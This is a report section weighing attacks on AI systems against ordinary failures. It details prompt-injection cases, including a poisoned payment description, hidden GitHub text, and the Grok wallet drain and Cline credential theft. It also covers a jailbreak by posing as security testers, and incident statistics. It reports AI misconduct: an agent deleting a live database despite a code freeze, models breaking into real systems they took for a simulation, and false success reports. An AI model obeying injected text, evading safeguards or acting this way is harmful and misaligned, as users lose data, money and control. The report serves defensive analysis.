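A serious objection to the phishing study is that it could have missed the most successful attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at pages that the detector couldn't classify with confidence. A good attack would make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never reach an analyst. The 2021 contest showed that this is possible, because every successful page there had to score below 10%. The researchers also picked out suspicious pages by eye, which favours crude changes over subtle ones. The ratio of 45 to 1 therefore can't be applied to all the pages that the detector got wrong.

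The objection is less persuasive as an argument that optimised attacks are common. Victims eventually notice stolen money or locked files, even if they never learn how the attacker got past the detector, and investigators can then recover and study the malware or phishing page. More importantly, attackers have little reason to use sophisticated methods while blurred logos and packed files still work. This could change if defenders stop these simpler methods. Raff and colleagues expect that adversarial machine learning would eventually become the easiest way to attack a company that improved only its ordinary security.

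Companies could measure undetected evasion better by checking a random sample of a model's decisions than by studying uncertain cases. Raff and colleagues recommend that experts do these checks regularly and carefully. If experts check 3,000 random decisions and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of the total. A service that scans ten million emails a day could still receive up to 10,000 attacks daily. A company that wants to rule out rarer attacks needs a much larger sample, and its experts have to be able to recognise malware that the detector missed.

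## Prompt injection and jailbreaks against deployed language models

Thousands of web pages contain text planted for language models, but little of it aims to steal anything, and the documented losses from such attacks are few and small. This is despite good reasons to expect language models to have made adversarial attacks more important in practice. Someone who redirects a language model may gain the use of everything the model can reach, which increasingly includes email, company files, software and money, whereas a spammer who fools a filter gets one more message delivered. The attack can also be a sentence in plain English, so it may take even less skill than blurring the logo on a phishing page.

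### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates a continuation. When an application asks the model to summarise a web page, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page all go into that sequence. Developers label the parts and train the model to give their own instructions priority, but this priority is a learned tendency and can fail. A well-designed database receives commands and values separately, so a customer can't erase a table by typing a command into the surname field, but language models have no reliable separation of this kind.

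In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into content that a model will read, to make it act against its user or operator. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), of the security company Blue41, describe an example in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. Bunq is a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, and its app has an assistant that answers questions about their accounts. Anyone who sends a customer money can write the description of the payment. In Blue41's test, the description of a €0.02 transfer contained instructions. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant received the description along with the other records, and the instructions could turn its answer into a convincing phishing message.

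A developer can't have the model ignore every instruction in the material it reads, because users may want it to follow some of them. For example, a programmer may want an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) to follow the installation steps on a project's web page. Whether a step is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the programmer wanted. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), of Google's AI security team, acknowledges that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

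### Text planted on web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as requests to ignore previous instructions. That half held 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The search produced 27,860 matches. Many were in articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches, individually or in groups of similar cases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight affected pages per million.

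Two services that scan internet-connected servers supplied another 3,312 injections. These help show what people try to achieve with injections, but not how common injections are, because the researchers retrieved only results that matched their phrases. The table covers all 15,387 injections, some of which have more than one aim.

| Aim of the injection | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model's work, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
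| Restricting the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, source, website or job applicant | 1,521 | 10% |
| Extracting secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 0.1% |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive. But the most common targets are programs that collect web pages in bulk, and in the Common Crawl sample, website operators had added 81% of the injections to their own sites. Many of these operators probably want to stop AI companies from copying their pages. Such an injection is still an adversarial attack, since somebody chose the text to make a model fail, but the harm is to a company whose scraper collects some random numbers. Far fewer injections threaten a user. Thirteen ask for secrets or hidden instructions, and another 157 contain commands,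 such as one to delete a database table.

Only 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. A filter that recognised those templates would catch nearly all the injections in this sample, but it might miss ones with new wording. The search was also more likely to find familiar wording. It would have missed instructions in other languages, in images, on pages behind a login, or on sites that show the text only to AI agents, so the count is a minimum.

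To test whether the injections worked, the team picked 100 different ones and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for commercial models. Models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received only a page's text, but 1.1% when they received its underlying code, which contains clues that a passage is hidden from human readers.

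In the same trials, the models failed 654 times because the page was too long for them to process. That is eight times the number of successful injections, even though every page contained an injection. Neither an attack nor distribution shift caused these failures, and a user notices them at once because there is no usable summary. A successful injection can go unnoticed, so the two counts are not comparable as measures of harm.

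If a model read web pages at random and injections worked 1.6% of the time, an injection would succeed on about one page in eight million. This estimate is rough because the team tested each injection once per model and format, regardless of how many pages it appeared on, and tested summarization rather than agents that can act. Agents also don't read pages at random. Injections were relatively common on job-listing and shopping sites, including some popular ones. A seller or applicant on these sites could profit from influencing an agent.

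For its April 2026 post *AI threats in the wild*, Google searched several editions of the same archive for known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify their intent, and had people check the results. It found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and attempts to keep agents away. The few injections that tried to steal data or delete files were unsophisticated, and mostly seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners.

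Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace the number would triple in a year. Google gave no absolute counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Some newer attacks have clearer financial motives. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. A company may also regard its own injections as a defence, though its purpose makes little difference to users with private files on their computers. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, as a measure against abuse, had sent AI agents prompts asking for data on the user's computer, and that it promised in December 2026 to stop.

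### Hidden text on GitHub

GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code, is a more tempting place for an attack. Many projects use AI agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes. These agents often hold credentials or can run commands, and anyone with an account can write text that the agents will read.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display to people but agents still receive. Two thirds of the items were from June to September 2026. Language models screened the 4.9 million items that contained hidden text. After discarding text that GitHub had copied from projects' own templates, the researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

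Hidden text meant for AI was confirmed in 2,281 items, or 16 per million. Two thirds (1,519) were projects' messages to their own agents. For example, an agent might leave a hidden note claiming a task so that others don't take it. Another 374 steered what an agent wrote, often by setting the language or tone of a code review. In 345 more, the text restricted what agents could do, asked them to identify themselves, or set traps for them. Only the remaining 43 were attacks, or one in 3.3 million of all items.

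The manual review confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that the language models had labelled as attacks. Relying on the automatic labels would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold.

The attacks on GitHub were more purposeful than most injections on the web. Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal secrets such as credentials, and 24 addressed a particular agent run by the project. Nine named the agent's actual tools or outputs, so the attacker must have studied the project beforehand. By contrast, one account wrote 11 of the 43, asking agents to follow the account and endorse its projects. Six attacks sent data to services popular with security researchers, so some of them may have been tests.

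Hidden text for AI rose from 7.0 to 15.4 items per million over the four months, but projects' messages to their own agents drove the increase. There were 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, and one account posted 11 of the June attacks in a single day. The growth in projects' own messages may still create a new weakness, because anyone who can comment can type the same text. Nakibly and Babo found 47 messages that record an approval or a skipped check, which an attacker might want to forge. They saw no attack that copied a project's real messages.

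They also replayed the 43 attacks against five models, using simulated tools so that the attacks could do no real damage. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, a small and fast model, carried out 8 of them at least partly, and the other four models carried out none. Projects often use small, fast models to sort every new bug report, so the most vulnerable model in the test is also likely to face these attacks. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the other four, gave no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, which stops an attack but also leaves the bug report unsorted.

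### EchoLeak and other demonstrations

EchoLeak is probably the best-known example of a serious weakness with no documented victim. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's messages and documents, leak internal information to an outsider. The attack worked if the recipient later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if they had never opened it or clicked on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and said no customers had been affected.

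The potential harm was large because many organisations used the same service and Copilot could retrieve confidential material. The shared service also made the repair easy, because Microsoft could protect every customer at once, whereas a sepsis model may need separate adjustment at each hospital. The evidence that nobody exploited EchoLeak comes mainly from Microsoft. Outsiders can't check it, and a victim might not have noticed an attack. Nakibly and Babo cite EchoLeak as confirmation that prompt injection affects products in real use, and it is good evidence for that. It should not be counted as a case of actual harm merely because harm was possible.

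Researchers continue to find such weaknesses quickly. In July 2026, four teams demonstrated different attacks on AI agents within ten days, including one against Anthropic's Claude for Chrome (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026). In a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies and raised spending limits (PYMNTS, *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds*, 2026). These results make it hard to argue that better models have solved the problem. They can't be used to estimate how often attacks cause harm in the real world, because the researchers decided how often to attack, as they did in the laboratory attacks on image classifiers.

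### Documented losses of money and credentials

Successful attacks on real victims are much harder to find, and the two best-documented cases both date from 2026.

The clearer financial loss occurred in May. Bankr, a service whose agent can trade cryptocurrency on instructions posted on X, had automatically created a wallet for the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), an X user posted a message in Morse code and Grok translated it in a public reply. Bankr's agent treated the reply as an order and sent 3 billion tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000, to a stranger's wallet. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the money had been returned, which leaves a loss of about $31,000 to $40,000 unless the rest was returned later.

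*AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the incident as realised harm to property, and the AI Incident Database also lists it. It is less obvious who the victim was, since whoever controlled Grok's account also controlled the wallet.

Translating Morse code is normal for a chatbot. The more serious fault was that Bankr's agent accepted another bot's public reply as permission to spend money. An earlier version ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but the developers didn't carry the protection over when they rewrote the agent. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients could have prevented or reduced the loss, however the two systems interpreted the post.

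The other case involved Cline, a company that makes a coding agent that programmers install on their computers. In December 2025 the company began using Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub and allowed it to run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone who opened a bug report could therefore try to get Claude to run commands for them, and could eventually reach the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February. The company then removed the bug-sorting agent within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong credential when it tried to cancel the exposed ones.

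On 17 February, someone used the remaining credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they hadn't asked for. Cline found no stolen user data. The victims lost some time and, briefly, control over what was on their computers, but the attacker could have used the same credential to send malware to all of them.

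Cline's account doesn't identify the thief or the bug report that started the attack. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to a specific report with an injection in its title. This is the best-documented successful attack on an agent of this kind, but Nakibly and Babo's study, the best measurement of attempts, would not have counted it because they searched for hidden text and everyone could see the title.

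Other losses have probably gone unreported. A company that discovers leaked data may never learn that an agent sent it, and if it does, it has little reason to publish the details. Two cases show that prompt injection causes real harm, but they are far too few to estimate the total harm.

### Jailbreaks and misuse

Prompt injection is usually an attack on the user by a third party, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to get around the model's safeguards. The victims of jailbreaks are often people who have never used the model. Developers can see some of this activity in their logs, and several publish reports about accounts they have banned.

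In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. It got past Claude's safeguards partly by posing as a security company doing legitimate testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, though Claude also reported false successes, including login details that didn't work. The case is unusually informative because Anthropic could observe both the failure of the safeguards and much of what followed.

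Even here, the intrusions might have happened without the jailbreak. State-backed groups were breaking into organisations long before language models existed, and this one could have hired more people or used an open model with its safeguards removed. The harm due to a jailbreak is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a gang steals $1 million with a jailbroken model and would have stolen $800,000 with other tools, the jailbreak accounts for $200,000. Nobody can observe how much the gang would have stolen with other tools, and that amount may rise as open models improve.

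Counts of AI-assisted crime don't solve this problem. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list, contains 289 reported cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly seem to have done so, including 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. The cases are graded by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI, and 146 have the highest grade. But attackers may not need a jailbreak to misuse AI. Requests to write a polite email or find a bug in code are usually legitimate, and a model can't always detect the ones that aren't. Only 119 entries name the model, and without the name it is hard to know whether there were any safeguards to defeat.

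Spain's data-protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and gained access to personal data, according to *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026). This case also raises the question of whether there was a jailbreak. Developers' reports can't always settle that, because an attacker who runs an open model on a private computer leaves nothing in a developer's logs.

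### More access and cheaper attempts

Most of the injections that researchers have collected fail, but a low success rate protects an agent only while attempts are few. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At the 0.6% success rate of injections against commercial models, 10 independent attempts have a 6% chance of at least one success, and 100 have a 45% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since an injection that has failed once against a model will often fail again. Attackers therefore need many different injections, which language models have made easy to write. Google expects injections to become more numerous and more sophisticated as attackers automate their work. Criminals were already developing tools for this by August 2026, as Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals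 Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

The harm from a successful injection depends on what the agent can access. A model that only summarises pages will usually do no worse than produce a bad summary, while an agent with a wallet can lose money within seconds. Total harm can therefore grow even as models become harder to fool. If the success rate halved while agents encountered ten times as many injections and the average loss per successful injection grew fivefold, expected losses would be 25 times as high.

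Limiting what an agent can do is more dependable than relying on the model to recognise every attack. Nakibly and Babo recommend that agents which read outsiders' bug reports hold no secrets and no permissions they don't need, and that software check who wrote a message before acting on it. In their replay, removing hidden comments stopped every attack that had otherwise succeeded, but it would also have deleted projects' legitimate messages, so they suggest removing only hidden comments written by outsiders. Cline has decided that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. Restrictions on spending and permissions also reduce the damage when an agent misreads an unfamiliar web page without any attacker involved. Training against injections would not necessarily do this.

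## What incident catalogues and surveys of organisations count

Crash investigations, hospital studies and scans of web pages each cover one kind of system, so it is hard to use them to compare attacks with ordinary failures. Incident catalogues and surveys of organisations cover many kinds of system, and some count both causes. Their results appear to conflict, and much of this conflict comes from differences in what people count as an attack. In one catalogue's labels, failure to generalise is the most common technical cause, but another project labelled about half of the same catalogue's incidents as intentional. In a widely quoted survey, more organisations reported adversarial attacks than performance failures.

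### Failure causes in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects public reports, many of them news stories, of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. It held 874 incidents in January 2025 and recorded 362 for 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). (Stanford HAI is a research institute at Stanford University.)

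Annotators have labelled some of these incidents with the system's goal, its methods and the technical causes of its failure. A "known" cause almost certainly contributed to the failure, and a "potential" cause probably did. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, named after this labelling scheme, shows the five most common causes of each type.

| Known cause | Incidents | Potential cause | Incidents |
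|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalisation failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

None of these labels refers to an attack, and several fit distribution shift. The table gives less support than it appears to for the view that shift does more harm than attacks, because a label for attacks could have as many as 36 incidents and still not appear among the known causes. "Generalisation failure" is also broader than distribution shift, since an overfitted model can fail on new data that resembles its training data.

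The labels also cover only a small part of the database. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, introduced the scheme after labelling 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database at the time. They gave each incident 3.8 causes on average, and slightly more than half of their labels were only "potential". The ten entries in the table add up to 342 labels, which at that average would come from about 90 incidents. Including rarer labels would raise that number, so annotators have probably labelled in the low hundreds of the database's more than 1,200 incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, confirm that nobody has applied any of the database's labelling schemes to all of it.

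The labelled incidents also seem to lean towards older kinds of AI. The most common goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents) and face recognition (24), ahead of chatbots (18). Poor generalisation is a familiar weakness of image-recognition systems, so it would probably rank lower if annotators labelled more of the recent incidents.

Even a careful label for an incident's cause is partly a guess. In one incident, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic, Facebook translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Pittaras and McGregor attribute the mistranslation to distributional bias and limited training data. They had no access to Facebook's model, so they relied on news reports, similar incidents and expert knowledge of translation software. The diagnosis is plausible, since Arabic has many dialects and some are rare in training data, but only Facebook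 could confirm it.

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, avoid the problem of coverage by classifying all 874 incidents by hand. They found reliability and robustness problems in 440 incidents (50.3%) and malicious use in 242 (27.7%). An incident could belong to several categories, and the 874 incidents have 1,350 labels in total. Two researchers labelled each incident independently and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

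Both categories are broader than the causes this report covers. "Reliability and robustness" includes self-driving cars that run red lights, whatever the reason. "Malicious use" includes jailbreaks and attempts to steal training data, but also harmful content that a model produces because someone asked for it. Still, most attacks on AI should fall within the 242 cases of malicious use. If they do, ordinary unreliability caused more of the incidents reported up to January 2025 than attacks and misuse combined, though how much of that unreliability came from distribution shift is unknown.

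### Fraud and deepfakes in the MIT tracker

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses the same database but has a language model classify every incident. The model tags about half of the incidents as intentionally caused. The largest risk category is "malicious actors", followed by failures and limitations of AI systems.

Most of these intentional incidents are not attacks on AI, so they need not contradict Gao and colleagues. The vast majority of those in the "malicious actors" category are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the AI systems involved are most often used to make deepfake videos. A criminal who uses such a video to persuade an accountant to transfer money is misusing the video generator, not attacking it, and a more robust generator would, if anything, make the fraud easier.

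Some frauds involve both misuse and an attack, such as using face-swapping software to get past a bank's identity check. A tracker that records only "fraud" groups this with the case of the deceived accountant, although a better identity check would help only against the face-swapping fraud.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 reported incidents involving generative AI, counting attacks separately from misuse. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them (40%), mostly through deepfakes. Weakness to adversarial prompting, the category closest to jailbreaks and prompt injection, contributed to 19 (4%).

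Li and colleagues have no category for distribution shift, so their counts can't be used to compare it with attacks. The closest categories are hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact (56 incidents), and failure to meet users' expectations, for example by producing gibberish (36 incidents). Neither is a good substitute, because a language model can hallucinate on an ordinary question.

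MIT also reports that the share of incidents due to "lack of capability or robustness" fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to fraud and manipulation rose every year. AI systems may have become more reliable, but the share could also have fallen without any drop in the number of failures. For example, if poor robustness had caused 70 incidents each year, its share would have dropped from 30% of the 233 incidents in 2024 to 19% of the 362 in 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, so the growth of deepfakes alone could explain much of the decline.

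MIT warns that the classifications should be treated as indicative. The tracker's developers report that the language model agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This suggests that the labels are reasonably reliable, but even perfect labels would cover only the incidents that people chose to report.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The clearest count of attacks and other failures concerns AI agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The team found 602 candidates in 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures and court records, then merged 115 duplicates. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation.

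The registry separates how an event became public from whether it caused realised harm, meaning a consequence that a real party suffered. EchoLeak, for instance, counts as a demonstration because it has no documented victim.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack "in the wild" | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) |
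| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Among events that harmed someone, attacks (92) and failures without an adversary (87) are almost equally common. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 59% of the records but only 5 of the 184 with realised harm, so counting all the weaknesses that researchers have found would make attacks seem by far the main problem with agents.

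Even this near-tie depends on which records one counts. The full registry includes events in which the AI system was only the target, such as when someone broke in to steal data, and others in which a person acted on its output. It also includes 44 records about physical systems that don't use generative AI, such as automated vehicles. Kumar and colleagues give enough detail to work out the numbers for narrower groups.

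| Records counted | Harmful attacks | Harmful failures with no adversary |
|---|---|---|
| All 487 | 92 | 87 |
| The 380 in which the agent itself acted | 44 | 77 |
| The 336 of those that involve generative AI | 44 | 34 |

In cases where the agent itself acted, failures without an adversary outnumber attacks 77 to 44. Excluding physical systems, attacks outnumber those failures 44 to 34. Physical systems had 43 harmful failures, none of which involved an attacker, and this fits the crash records, where confirmed attacks are very rare.

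The categories still don't correspond exactly to adversarial attacks and distribution shift. The registry's routes to an incident include misuse, so people may have carried out some of the 110 attacks with an agent rather than against it. Failures without an adversary include destructive commands, posts that nobody asked for, and errors in controlling a vehicle. The registry doesn't record whether the agent's situation differed from its training data, so distribution shift caused at most all 87 harmful failures in that category, and possibly far fewer.

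None of these figures is a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that they sampled public disclosures, not agents in use. The registry has no figures on how many tasks agents completed without trouble or how many attacks they resisted. The percentages also depend on who publishes. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in the narrowest group, and none of the 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The share rises only because some researchers' blog posts and reports are left out.

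Comparing agents by their degree of independence would be equally misleading. In the same group, 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents involve realised harm, compared with 8% for assistants that act only when a user asks. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 records about assistants are disclosures or demonstrations, which almost never involve a victim, while most records about fully autonomous agents come from real attacks and failures.

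The recorded incidents also vary greatly in scale. A malware campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record, and so does a single user's lost file, so the number of records doesn't measure total harm.

Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for agents, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest that could affect which events they collected and how they labelled them. Such a company benefits if agents appear to be under attack, though the registry's emphasis on failures without an attacker does not obviously serve this interest. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so there is no independent measure of how consistently people would apply the labels.

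The registry is probably more useful for finding gaps in tests than for estimating risk. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, each containing an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent could pass them all and still delete a user's files when no attacker is involved.

### The Replit deletion and Anthropic's simulation cases

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a service for building software, reportedly deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. The agent was working on the user's task and could run several important commands without asking for approval each time. The registry counts this as a failure with no adversary and with realised harm, because real data were lost.

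It is much less clear that distribution shift was the cause. A request not to change anything is ordinary English, and coding agents see many databases in training, so the agent may have made an error in a familiar situation. But the combination of a long task, a live database and a freeze might have been rare in its training data, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. In either case, the deletion required permission to change the live database, and withholding that permission during the freeze would have prevented the loss.

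Anthropic's 2026 cases, in which its models treated real systems as part of a simulation and broke into them, are harder to label. "Failure with no adversary" seems the best fit, because nobody had supplied an input designed to make the models misbehave. But the break-ins happened during tests, and the registry's category of research demonstrations can include a controlled test that harms a real outsider. To the system's owner, the intrusion would look much like any other attack. Under any of these labels, the harm is realised if the owner suffered a consequence.

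Such choices can change which category is larger. Reclassifying three harmful records from attacks to failures would change the registry's overall totals from 92 attacks and 87 failures to 89 attacks and 90 failures.

These cases were not adversarial attacks on the models, because nobody chose the input to make them err. Distribution shift is a possible cause if the models had learned mainly from simulated exercises and differences in a real network misled them. But if the real network looked like an exercise, its data were largely familiar, and the more important fault would be that the test allowed the models to reach outside systems.

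### The AI Index survey

Surveys can reach organisations that never publicise their failures. The best-known figures come from a McKinsey survey on how organisations manage the risks of AI, included in Stanford HAI's annual *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Wanyoike (2025), in *AI-related types of incidents reported by organizations in the past two years*, summarises the results for a Kenyan newspaper: 56% reported adversarial attacks, 55% privacy violations, 51% unintended decisions, 47% model bias and 46% performance failures.

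These figures put attacks ten percentage points ahead of performance failures, but Wanyoike's summary gives neither the wording of the question nor the group to which the percentages apply. More than half of the organisations surveyed had suffered an adversarial attack in two years if the percentages apply to all of them, but the share could be much lower if they apply only to organisations that had experienced an AI incident. If one in ten had experienced an incident, for example, 5.6% of all the organisations surveyed had suffered an attack.

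The narrower group is more likely to be the base, because the five percentages add up to 255%, which means the average respondent reported at least two and a half kinds of incident. This is believable for organisations that already knew they had had an incident, but would be surprising for organisations in general. The order of the causes is the same either way, as long as all five percentages share one base.

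The summary could also mislead readers into thinking that 56% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database were attacks, because it mentions the database alongside the survey. The two are separate sources, and the database's own labels don't support that figure.

AI News reports that in the 2026 AI Index's newer survey results, the share of organisations that had experienced three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The share that rated their incident response as "excellent" fell from 28% in 2024 to 18% in 2025. These figures cover the number of incidents and how well organisations handled them, so they don't update the comparison between attacks and performance failures. If half of all organisations had several incidents each, the 362 in the AI Incident Database for 2025 would be a tiny fraction of the total. The gap may again be partly due to a narrower group of respondents.

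### What practitioners mean by an attack

More detailed surveys suggest that respondents use the word "attack" loosely. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with AI and asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers then asked them to describe what had happened.

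| Description | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Attack on machine learning | 5 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Missing or too vague to classify | 9 |

Only five of the 24 descriptions fitted an attack on machine learning. Two of them concerned self-driving cars that had misread images and planned dangerous paths, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. If nobody had, these were ordinary errors or distribution shift. Excluding these two leaves three cases among 139 people, or about 2%. In one, job seekers had spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. In another, workers who labelled training data delayed or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. The third respondent wrote only that someone had retrained systems to give false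 results.

Some of the nine unclear answers may also describe real attacks. Even if all nine do, the total would be 12 of 139, or 9%, still about half the original figure.

Other answers in the same survey also show people confusing attacks with accidents. One respondent described "something kind of like a poisoning attack" on a malware detector. A very common family of malware had dominated the training data and made the new model worse than the old one. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter rather than an attacker. Six people who considered evasion relevant to their work added that it wasn't really a security issue, and one suggested it might be overfitting.

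If respondents to the AI Index survey used "adversarial attack" in the same way, its 56% would include data breaches, stolen passwords and unexplained errors. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the other survey's results can't be used to correct the 56%, but they are a good reason not to treat it as a measurement of attacks on AI models.

Grosse and colleagues' sample probably overstates how common attacks are, too. They recruited partly through an online community for a tool that tests models against attacks, and about 11% of respondents worked in IT security. Some people they contacted declined because they had no experience of the subject, so those who had seen an attack were presumably more likely to answer.

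In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a later survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked what access outsiders had to AI systems. About 4% worked on systems where an outsider could both submit inputs and inspect the model, as many laboratory attacks require. About 35% worked on systems where an outsider could submit inputs but not inspect the model. Nearly half said outsiders couldn't query the model at all.

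All six kinds of attack in the study were possible on at least some systems, but researchers often assume more access than attackers usually have. These results make it hard to believe that 56% of all organisations had suffered attacks on their models, although employees and customers can attack systems that the general public can't reach. The survey dates from 2023 and excluded people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about prompt injection, which needs no direct access to the model.

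The earliest of these studies measured worry rather than incidents. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 22 of them in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. They asked which attack on machine learning would affect each organisation most. Poisoning came first with 10 votes, followed by model stealing with 6. Adversarial examples got 2 votes, and physical ones, such as stickers on road signs, got none. (The published votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.)

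Some interviewees worried about poisoning because of what had happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, so that famous incident may have influenced the ranking more than their own experience did. One security analyst said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with phishing emails and malware. The researchers deliberately left out distribution shift and natural corruption, so the interviews can't show whether organisations feared attacks more than accidents.

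Gao and colleagues asked 86 practitioners to rate the importance of malicious use and reliability on a scale from 1 to 5. Malicious use averaged 4.35 and reliability 4.27, a difference too small to mean much. But reliability problems were nearly twice as common as malicious use in the incidents that the same researchers classified, so these ratings are a poor guide to what appears in incident reports.

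### Why the counts disagree

People disagree partly because they define an incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the OECD and the European Union's AI Act require actual harm. An attack that researchers demonstrate on a live product may therefore count under one definition but not another. Li and colleagues went further and assumed the worst when they lacked information. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they classified the case as if the decision were wrong, although nobody knew whether it was. The Agent Incident Registry, by contrast, would require evidence of a real consequence.

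There is also no agreement on whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. The 467 Tesla crashes that fit NHTSA's three patterns could be one entry about Autopilot or 467 entries. Distribution shift often causes the same error repeatedly, so counting each product once could hide much of the resulting harm. The same is true of counting a phishing campaign once when it uses one trick on a million people.

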